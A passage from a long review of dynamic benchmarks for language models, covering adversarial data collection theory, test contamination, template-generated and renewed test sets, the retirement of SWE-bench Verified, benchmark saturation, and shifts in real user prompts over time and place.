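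The problem gets worse as models improve, because there are fewer real mistakes to find. If the real mistakes cover only 1% of the target, five in six returned errors are noise, and the share in the next round is about 47%. Shirali and colleagues prove that the share remains substantial for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε. Models trained on such data may do badly on the correctly labeled items.

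The theory leaves out label checks like ANLI's, which remove disputed items. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for the factual accuracy of research by AI agents, instead uses disagreements to repair labels. When a model's answer differs from the benchmark's label, an expert or a trusted agent audits the item, and the organizers update the benchmark before scoring the model.

Random label noise does less harm to ordinary fixed tests. These tests don't filter for items that a model got wrong, so the noise doesn't build up. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt's group has proved that noisy labels needn't prevent reliable rankings, and that with unreliable annotators it is best to collect just one label per item.

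### A design with two levels

The core of shared mistakes survives because annotators examine one model at a time. If they examined the vote instead, the core would make up the whole batch of mistakes. Shirali and colleagues propose a design that does this:

1. Run three rounds as before and combine the models into vote A.
2. Have annotators find A's mistakes, mix them with the starting data, and run three more rounds to produce vote B.
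3. Mix the starting data with the mistakes of A and B, and run three more rounds to produce vote C.
4. Take the majority answer of A, B and C.

The result has an error of order ε³. The constant in the proof is 543, so at ε = 5% the bound is 6.8%, worse than the 2.75% for vote A alone. Without the constant, it would be 0.0125%. The two-level bound is better only if ε is below about 2%. At ε = 1%, it is 0.054%, half the bound for three rounds. The researchers show that the error can remain as high as ε³/2, so the second level does not reduce it to ε⁴, even though one level turns ε into ε².

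This design needs nine rounds of annotation, which have to happen in sequence because teams working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. A third level would need 27 rounds. The longest experiment the researchers knew of had 20 rounds. The finished system also has to run nine models for every answer.

Shirali and colleagues considered an alternative based on boosting, a method that combines many simple models, adding each new one to improve on the inputs that the combination handles worst. With ε = 5%, the error would be guaranteed to be at most 1.7% after 10 rounds and 0.03% after 20, and this bound would keep falling with more rounds. But the organizers would have to calculate a weight for every possible input after each round, which is infeasible for language.

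### Simulations on images and sentence pairs

To see whether stalling happens outside the worst case, the researchers simulated the rounds on CIFAR-10 and on 50,000 items from SNLI. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it classified correctly, so that a network of the same design could get every item right. Instead of annotators, they used a program that gave more weight to the items each new network missed.

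The simulations covered 100 sequences on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. In both, the average error of the vote stayed above zero, even after 20 or more rounds. But the networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the first one for SNLI labeled only 68% of its own training items correctly. The simulations also measured errors on the training items, so they don't show how the vote would perform on new text.

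The researchers then checked whether the worst sequences resembled the one in their proof. They measured how many of the mistakes shared by pairs of networks the vote also made. On CIFAR-10, this measure at round 4 correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25. On SNLI, the measure at round 6 correlated at 0.68 with the final error. A shared core therefore seems to be one cause of stalling in practice, though on CIFAR-10 the measure leaves about four fifths of the variation in error unexplained.

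In their CIFAR-10 results, the vote's error at round 4 had a correlation of only 0.18 with its error at round 25, so many sequences must have changed rank. This casts doubt on their suggestion that good sequences stay good, which they based on how little the spread between sequences changed from round to round.

### Which assumptions matter

Real annotators find only some of a model's mistakes, and probably the more obvious ones. Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming perfect annotators strengthens their negative results, since progress can stall even with ideal help. This is true if real annotators merely find fewer mistakes, but annotators who deliberately looked for inputs that all earlier models had missed could find the core quickly. The three-round bound depends on the assumption of perfect annotators, because its proof requires each batch to represent all of a model's mistakes.

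The theory also assumes that developers reach the same ε in every round, even though the data get harder. RoBERTa still misclassified more than half of ANLI's test items from rounds 2 and 3 after training on all three rounds, so assuming a constant ε is optimistic.

Developers usually release one model rather than several that vote, and the bound for the third model alone is 15%. Voting also helps only if the models make different mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 coding agents, all based on Claude models, on 55 programming tasks. In every round, there was at least one task that none of the 30 agents solved, and a majority failed on 23 tasks. However, none of these agents had trained on the others' failures, and in the theory this training keeps the models' mistakes from overlapping.

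Stalling is a worst case, and real projects may avoid it. In the 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs, adversarial data became the better training data only in later rounds. That experiment compared training data for a single model, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about votes.

The theory's most important limit for robustness is that it assumes a fixed target distribution, so it proves nothing about performance after a future shift. A lower error on the target does give some protection through the w-fold bound. If no input becomes more than ten times as common and the right answers stay the same, reducing the error from 5% to 2.75% lowers the worst-case post-shift error from 50% to 27.5%. But the bound doesn't cover inputs that were never in the target, and any other method that reduced the error equally would give the same protection.

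### Later theory

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyzes when hard examples are the best training data for simple linear classifiers with plentiful data. "Hard" here means close to the boundary between the two answers, which is not the same as having fooled a model. If the labels are good and the program that selects examples is reliable, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error for a given amount of training data. If the labels come from a flawed source, keeping the easiest examples is better.

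*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) goes further for the case of perfect labels and perfect selection. When there are far more examples than input dimensions, it is best to keep only the hardest examples, twice as many as there are dimensions (80 examples for 40 dimensions). Having 100 times as much data to choose from then reduces the error by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 without selection. Both analyses model a single round of selection, not repeated rounds.

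Developers and organizers may also have conflicting interests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that formal game models become intractable with many different actors, and instead simulates the actors, using language models for some of the roles. In its simulations, keeping test items private did not always bring scores closer to user satisfaction.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that annotators find every mistake and instead has each round return just one counterexample. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 items is positive and the learner has to guess which. A hostile opponent can reply each time only that the guessed item is negative, so the learner may need 999 rounds. If the counterexample is instead chosen at random from the items on which the guess and the truth disagree, it is either the guessed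 item or the positive one, so each wrong guess has a 50% chance of revealing the answer.

With random counterexamples, the learner can choose guesses so that each reply has at least a 50% chance of eliminating half of the remaining rules. Finding the right rule among a million would take about 40 rounds on average. Progress does not stall, because the learner never returns to a rule that an earlier counterexample has excluded. The result requires correct labels and a finite set of rules that includes the right one. The target can change between rounds, but only if all earlier answers remain correct. New slang or a new law can make old answers wrong, and then a learner that never forgets them would be at a disadvantage.

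## Test sets that are renewed or generated afresh

The other two kinds of dynamic benchmark, renewal over time and generation at test time, change the items without targeting a model's mistakes. Both are designed mainly to prevent contamination, which they do fairly well, but they are weaker tests of distribution shift because the new items usually come from the same kind of source as the old ones.

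### Contamination in fixed tests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish two forms of contamination. In exact contamination, a test item appears word for word in the training data. In syntactic contamination, the training data contain a lightly altered copy, for example with synonyms or different punctuation. Researchers disagree about whether the second form should count as contamination, because recall is hard to separate from reasoning when the wording has changed.

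Several methods can help prevent or detect the leak of a fixed test into training data, but each has a weakness. Test makers can put a unique marker, called a canary string, in the test files so that developers can filter those files out, but this works only if developers look for the marker. Encrypting the files keeps web crawlers from reading the items until someone exposes the key. Hiding the answers prevents models from learning them, but it also prevents outsiders from analyzing errors. Developers can search their training data for word sequences from the test, but this misses reworded copies, and outsiders rarely have the data to run the search themselves.

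Most evidence of contamination is therefore indirect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to pretraining data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common problems may also be easier, which would produce some gap even without memorization. Publication dates give a cleaner comparison. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models' performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell sharply on problems published after their training data ended.

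### Tests that use recent material

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) continually collects new problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A lower score on the later problems suggests contamination, but the later contests may also have been harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps distinguish these explanations. If its score falls at the same date as the first model's, the contests probably got harder.

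LiveBench covers more kinds of task. In 2024 it had 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. For one task, a program adds typing errors to recent research abstracts, and the model must correct the errors without changing anything else. Other tasks are logic puzzles that a program generates, so LiveBench has both renewed and generated questions. A program scores every answer, which avoids the biases of human or AI judges. *Position* (2026) analyzes more recent results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets.

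Each update is meant to replace about a sixth of the questions, so that the whole set turns over in roughly six months. The organizers replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep new questions private for a month. White and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions for the first two updates. This is limited evidence of stable rankings, because successive versions shared about nine in ten of their questions. The first update only added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000.

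Some software engineering benchmarks are also renewed. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from an open-source project. The model must change the code to fix the bug, and the project's own tests check whether the change works. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new tasks like these automatically. It flags a result as possibly contaminated if the test includes bug reports from before the model's release, and it runs each model five times because agents' results vary. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists more than 21,000 SWE-rebench tasks from 3,468 code repositories, compared with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories in a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live.

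*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that models score much lower on SWE-bench-Live than on the fixed sets. Contamination of the fixed sets may explain part of the gap, but the new tasks also come from different projects, so they may be harder.

Chen and colleagues also note that renewal needs continuing human work and that organizers often neglect to verify the new items. They add that contests reuse old problems, so a newly published problem may not be new to the model. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that the supply of natural software tasks depends on how fast people develop software and how much it costs to check each task. Its method therefore learns from past bug fixes to generate new tasks.

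### One template, three variants

The simplest generators fill in templates. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. If a is the number sold in April and d is the divisor, the answer is a + a/d. The template can produce these variants:

| Clips in April (a) | Clips in May | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Half as many (d = 2) | 48 + 24 = 72 |
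| 30 | A fifth as many (d = 5) | 30 + 6 = 36 |
| 60 | A quarter as many (d = 4) | 60 + 15 = 75 |

The template also needs conditions on its numbers. If Natalia sold 50 clips in April and a quarter as many in May, the total would be 62.5 clips. The program therefore has to choose a value of a that is divisible by d.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote templates like this for 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. Automated checks confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers. The team also reviewed by hand ten versions per template and every question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

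Templates also let researchers control difficulty by adding clauses to a problem. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. If there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, it costs $18. As the researchers added clauses, models' accuracy fell and varied more from one set to another.

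*DyVal* (2023) starts from a random graph instead of an existing question. Some nodes hold numbers, and the others combine them. For example, a is 3, b is 5, c is a + b, and d is c × a. Rules turn the graph into sentences, and the model must find the value of the last node, here 24. Adding nodes and connections makes the problem harder. This method can produce far more kinds of calculation than a single template, but the sentences still follow a few fixed patterns.

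### Scores on new versions of old problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on their 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This variation is no larger than chance would produce, though they take it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The variation does show that models can solve one version of a problem and fail another, because every set uses the same templates.

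Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their score range on the new versions. This pattern fits contamination, but it is less conclusive than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have had slightly easier numbers. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for newer models. A language model wrote a formula for each problem, proposed new numbers and planned the edits to the text. Ordinary code then calculated the new answer and made the edits. The Natalia variant with 30 clips comes from this study.

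The researchers began with problems that GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, had answered correctly. They used three datasets: GSM8K and two simpler ones, MAWPS and MultiArith. The accuracies were:

| Model | GSM8K, all original questions | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
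| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, measured from 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models had missed some of the original questions. Gemma4 answered 1,627 of the 2,000 originals correctly. Even if all of these were among the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right, Gemma4's accuracy on those 1,885 would be only 86%. Its drop may therefore be closer to 12 points than to 26, and DeepSeek-R1's closer to 7 than to 19. These estimates are rough, because the final test used only 732 of the 1,885 questions, and those 732 may have been easier than the rest.

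Part of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop is probably due to chance. The researchers selected questions the model had answered correctly once, and it might miss a few of them on a second attempt even with the same numbers. The results on MAWPS and MultiArith are easier to interpret. All three models could handle new numbers when the problems were short and regular.

### Rewritten programs

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to code. Its framework rewrites a program without changing what the program does. It can rename variables, turn "5" into "7 − 2", replace one kind of loop with another, or add a condition that is always true. The models then have to predict the rewritten program's output or translate the program into another programming language.

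Renaming a variable can change a model's answer because a descriptive name gives a hint. In one example, GPT-4o mini gave the right output for a function with a variable called "lists". When the variable was called "var1", it answered with a single number, although the function returns a list. DeepSeek V3 got both versions right.

On CodeNet, one of the translation tests, the scores included:

| Model | Original | New constants | New loops, constants and names | New conditions, constants and names |
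|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.7% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.2% | 72.5% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92.7% | 74.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 86.3% | 71.7% | 58.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.1% | 63.3% | 40.7% | 73.6% |

The three Qwen models ranked by size on the original test and in the reverse order in the last column. Guan and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible cause. However, the columns don't cover the same programs, because a rewritten test includes only programs to which the changes apply. Only 100 of CodeNet's 200 programs have a loop that the framework can convert. If programs with loops are harder to translate, scores would fall even without rewriting. The small test sets also make the rankings uncertain.

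A separate experiment gives more direct evidence about contamination. The team trained a small Qwen model on CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, until its score had roughly tripled. The training had almost no effect on the model's score when the programs were rewritten with new loops, constants and names. Rewriting can therefore make memorized answers nearly useless. But the rewriting rules are public, so a developer could also train on rewritten programs.

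Rewritten code may also be unlike anything a programmer would write, such as the always-true condition "(8 > 6) or (8 < 6)". A drop in score on such code could mean that the model had memorized the original, that the extra arithmetic made the task harder, or that the style was unfamiliar. Only the unfamiliar style is a distribution shift, and users are unlikely to cause it.

### Which drops shrink in stronger models

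Changing names has little effect on the better models. On CRUXEval, replacing variable names with numbered ones lowered DeepSeek V3's score by 1.9 points, compared with 20.7 for StarCoder2 15B, a much weaker model. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new numbers in school mathematics problems made a negligible difference to GPT-4o's score. Llama 3 8B also had a small drop in those tests, so strength isn't the whole explanation. GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three models in the 2026 study, lost the least on new numbers.

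Other drops have been more persistent. Rewriting constants in CRUXEval lowered the scores of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini by about 19 points each, and the largest Qwen model's score fell more than the smallest's. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how much of the weakness remains in those models.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed test of 500 tasks. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly scored. Leading developers then routinely reported their results on the test when they released a model. After a year and a half, in February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting them.

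The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. The most common problem was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless it included a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked for extra features. For example, one task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

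About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore noise, unless a model somehow knew the hidden requirements.

Some models had apparently seen test tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5 had seen the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so a judge model checked the strongest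 cases for such leaks. The result shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this had raised their scores.

OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models it tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, which could give OpenAI a strategic reason to retire it. However, the examples of faulty tests are public, so anyone can check them.

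OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, in which the Center for AI Safety explains why it adopted the benchmark for its dashboard. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. Many had the same faults as before. Others had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which helps explain how models could score 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken. Because the errors can raise or lower scores, adjusting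 the maximum score is not enough to correct for them.

Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, because others could have used the verdicts to recalculate their scores without the broken tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an "audit trail" containing a list of faults, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

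Renewing the test set would have fixed only part of the problem. Models can't remember the solutions to new bug reports, but the tests still come from programmers who wanted to check one particular change. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to this and now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro went from difficult to nearly saturated in less than a year. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how common saturation is and which features of a benchmark go with it. They collected the top five scores on each of 60 language benchmarks and calculated a saturation index:

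index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to distinguish and near 0 when they are far apart. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Their standard error is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so a test with 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.8, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error would be ten times smaller, so the difference would be clear and the index would be almost 0. The researchers chose the square root so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed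 in a similar order, but most moved to a different category. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice.

The study's other findings include:

- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. The trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a joint analysis.
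- **Size.** Larger tests were less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, because more items give a smaller standard error.
- **Hidden test data.** Benchmarks with private items were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison less certain.
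- **Templates.** The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.

Keeping test data hidden guards against contamination, but a test can saturate without being contaminated. The finding about hidden data would therefore not make secrecy pointless, even if it were based on more private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly to delay saturation. This is plausible, but their data describe each benchmark at one point in time, so they don't test whether updates help.

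### Criteria for a dynamic test

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging dynamic benchmarks:

| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the benchmark's answers match the true ones |
| Scalability | How many items the method produces for a given cost |
| Collision | How much two versions of the test overlap |
| Stable complexity | How much difficulty varies between versions |
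| Diversity | How much the items differ from the original set and between versions |
| Interpretability | How easily people can follow the way an item was made |

They find that LiveBench does not support four of the six criteria: scalability, collision, stable complexity and diversity. LiveCodeBench does not support the last three of these. GSM-Symbolic does well except on scalability, since people have to write each template. Methods in which a language model writes the items lack interpretability.

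Correctness matters most when researchers interpret a drop in scores. Chen and colleagues cite LatestEval, which uses language models to write questions about recent texts. Human checkers found problems in about 10% of its items. If all of these had wrong answers, a perfect model would score about 90%, and the missing 10 points could look like a lack of robustness. Careful checks reduce such errors but also narrow the test. Barker and colleagues kept only 39% of the GSM8K problems they started with. One common difficulty was that a problem mentioned the same quantity twice, so changing only the first mention made the text contradict itself. Longer and more varied problems are more likely to repeat a quantity, so the checks probably removed more of them.

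Scores from different versions of a test are also not directly comparable if the difficulty changes. On LiveBench, the average scores of unchanged models fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates because the organizers replaced easier questions with harder ones. LiveBench therefore tests 40 to 50 current models on each version, but this costs more than reusing published scores and works only while the older models remain available. Organizers could also keep some questions in every version to measure the change in difficulty, but those questions would gradually become contaminated.

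The proposed measure of stability compares generated versions with each other, not with the original test. If every version is harder than the original by the same amount, the measure shows perfect stability, and researchers may still mistake the extra difficulty for contamination. Rewriting constants as sums could have this effect, since it adds a step to every calculation.

### New draws from one narrow source

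None of the six criteria concerns whether the items resemble what users ask. The items a template produces are all i.i.d. draws from one narrow source, no matter how many there are. The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 templates, so they provide far less evidence about school mathematics in general than 5,000 separate questions would. SQuAD has a similar limitation because its test questions cluster in 46 articles.

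Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the kind of question, not only the numbers. Their GSM-NoOp variant adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, among the strongest tested, did significantly worse. New numbers alone had not revealed a weakness this large, which appeared only after someone thought to add irrelevant details to the generator.

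Renewed tests cover a wider range, but they also keep using much the same sources. LiveBench's new questions still come from mathematics contests, news articles, research abstracts and public datasets, not from ordinary users.

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that static tests have structural faults, whereas the remaining problems with dynamic tests can feasibly be solved. As evidence, it cites sharp drops in MMLU and GSM8K scores when researchers reorder the answers, reword the questions or add distractions. It concludes that researchers should generate tests at the time of evaluation.

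The argument is sound for contamination, which nobody can undo once public items have leaked. But fixed tests can also expose the sensitivity to wording that the paper describes, as HANS and the contrast sets did. Faulty scoring, as in SWE-Bench Pro, isn't specific to fixed tests, and generating items automatically may make it worse.

Wrong answers and drifting difficulty in dynamic tests seem fixable with more checking and retesting. A generator's narrow range is harder to fix, because generating more items never adds a new kind of item. Designers can add new kinds, as the kiwi problem shows, but only ones they have thought of, and fixed stress tests have the same limit.

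## Records of real use and of change over time

Logs of real use include kinds of questions that test designers did not anticipate, and they show how often people ask each kind. If the logs have dates, researchers can also test a model on text written after its training data. However, logs rarely include correct answers, and it is often hard to tell whether a lower score on newer text comes from the passage of time or some other difference.

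### Tests that follow dated text

A random split mixes text from different years, so the test set is no newer than the training set. *Mind the Gap* (2021) argues against random splits because language data form a time series. A deployed model learns from past text and must respond to later text, so researchers should train models on earlier text and test them on later text.

Facts change over time, as language does. In *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program can regenerate the test for any period, using templates to turn each fact into a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. The program then compares one quarter with the next and sorts the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Unlike a single overall score, this sorting distinguishes a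 model that is out of date, which fails only on updated facts, from one that fails on unchanged facts because it forgot or never learned them.

The team tested 11 versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on Twitter posts up to successive quarters, from late 2019 to mid-2022. In one example, the models had to give the surname of the British prime minister. The standard RoBERTa models gave the names of earlier prime ministers, which may have been correct when the training text was written. A version trained on posts up to 2019 answered "Boris", which identifies the right person but counts as wrong in a strict comparison with "Johnson". Tests of changing facts therefore need a date for every answer and a scoring rule that separates format errors from outdated knowledge.

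### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

The vocabulary of hate speech changes quickly. The word "gammon", for example, refers to a kind of ham but has also become a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such changes. The models included GPT-4o, smaller open models and two commercial moderation services.

The first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, and calculated F1 scores for each year. The second used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, where one sentence contains a word that was new or had a new meaning between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". A robust model should give both sentences the same label.

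In the first experiment, most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the years and better at recognizing harmless ones. Some of the F1 scores were:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, other posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FLAN-T5-large, hateful posts | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Approximate share of hateful posts | 50% | 38% | 32% | 29% |

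Most of GPT-4o's decline could be label shift, meaning a change in the share of posts that were hateful, with no change in language. The smallest FLAN-T5 model, in the last row of the table, apparently labeled every post as harmless, so its yearly scores show roughly what share of the posts was hateful. That share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, which lowers its F1 score for hateful posts. A classifier that always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others would score 0.76 in 2017 and 0.63 in 2022. This is a simpler explanation than the one Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest, which is that the models relied on older word associations.

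In the second experiment, six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4%, and Perspective API, Google's moderation service, on 2.9%. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym might also change some labels, so these rates don't isolate the effect of new words. A low rate is not always a good sign, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never changes it.

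Both experiments included four versions of RoBERTa trained on successive rounds of Dynabench's hate speech data. The first-round version did better than the later three in both, so the extra adversarial rounds did not improve performance on these posts or on new words.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four static hate speech benchmarks. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and seven were negative. The static benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.36 with each other. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance as language changes.

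The evidence for this is weak. With 20 models, the 90% intervals are wide, and all eight include zero. Even a single correlation of 0.36 would have an interval that just reaches zero. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the Singapore posts come from a different community and were labeled by different people. The yearly scores allow a cleaner comparison. Ranking the models by the average of their two F1 scores gives a correlation of about 0.89 between the 2017 and 2022 rankings. The order of the models therefore hardly changed in five years, so the disagreement with the static benchmarks probably comes mainly from the source of the posts or the labeling.

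All the models with a known training cutoff were trained on data from 2021 or later, so most of the posts were written before their training ended. The first experiment therefore provides little evidence about how models handle language that appears after training.

### Real prompts by time, user group and place

The most extensive study of shifts in real prompts is the one that Seegmiller and Preum published in April 2026. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, whose makers offered free access to OpenAI models to people who agreed to share their conversations. After keeping only unique English prompts and the first exchange of each conversation, the researchers had 479,000 prompts with responses, from April 2023 to May 2024. They created 192 pairs of training and test data along three lines:

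- **Time (64 pairs).** They divided the prompts into 12 periods of equal size, trained a model on the earlier ones and tested it on a later one.
- **User group (56 pairs).** They defined eight groups by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, then trained on one group and tested on another.
- **Place (72 pairs).** They trained on prompts from one of nine cities or regions, such as Tokyo or California, and tested on another.

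The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5) on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. For each test source, they also trained an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from that source, excluding the test prompts. Each fine-tuned model was paired with an oracle, and both answered the same 100 test prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose the better response or declared a tie.

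Four statistics measured the shift itself. The most sensitive, MAUVE, compares how often different kinds of text occur in two samples. Its score is near 1 for similar samples and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
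| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model loses to one trained on the new source's data, was 73%. For user groups, the paper gives both 87% and 88%. Loss rates don't measure a fall in accuracy, since a model could lose 88% of comparisons by giving slightly less suitable answers each time, even if all its answers were acceptable. Two equally good models that tie on 16% of prompts would each lose 42%, so the 44% loss rate for change over time reflects only a small disadvantage.

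That disadvantage grew with the gap between training and test periods, as did the shift measured by MAUVE. Later prompts also tended to be longer and to specify a format, while earlier ones were more casual. But MAUVE did not predict the losses across the three kinds of shift. User groups differed least by that measure, yet models lost about twice as often across groups as across time periods.

Part of the explanation may be that the oracles for time had less of an advantage. An oracle for period 5 was trained on periods 0 to 5, and the model it was compared with might have been trained on periods 0 to 2, so half of the oracle's training data came from the same periods as the other model's. The oracles for user groups and places were trained only on data from the test source. Some heavy users sent many variations of one template, such as a request for a very short chat message, so the training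 data for an oracle of this second kind may have included near-copies of test prompts, along with OpenAI's answers. The results would then resemble contamination more than a general failure to serve new users.

The win rates of 1% to 2% are surprisingly low. The two models in each comparison started from the same base and learned from similar amounts of data, so neither should have had a clear advantage on many ordinary prompts. The size of these losses is best treated with caution until other researchers repeat the experiment with human judges. Differences between places may also partly reflect language. One prompt from Paris was in French, although the researchers had tried to keep only English ones.

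The study also covers only small models, one free service and prompts from 2023 and 2024. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but a leading model trained on far more varied prompts might lose much less. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' messages and then offers it to different customers.

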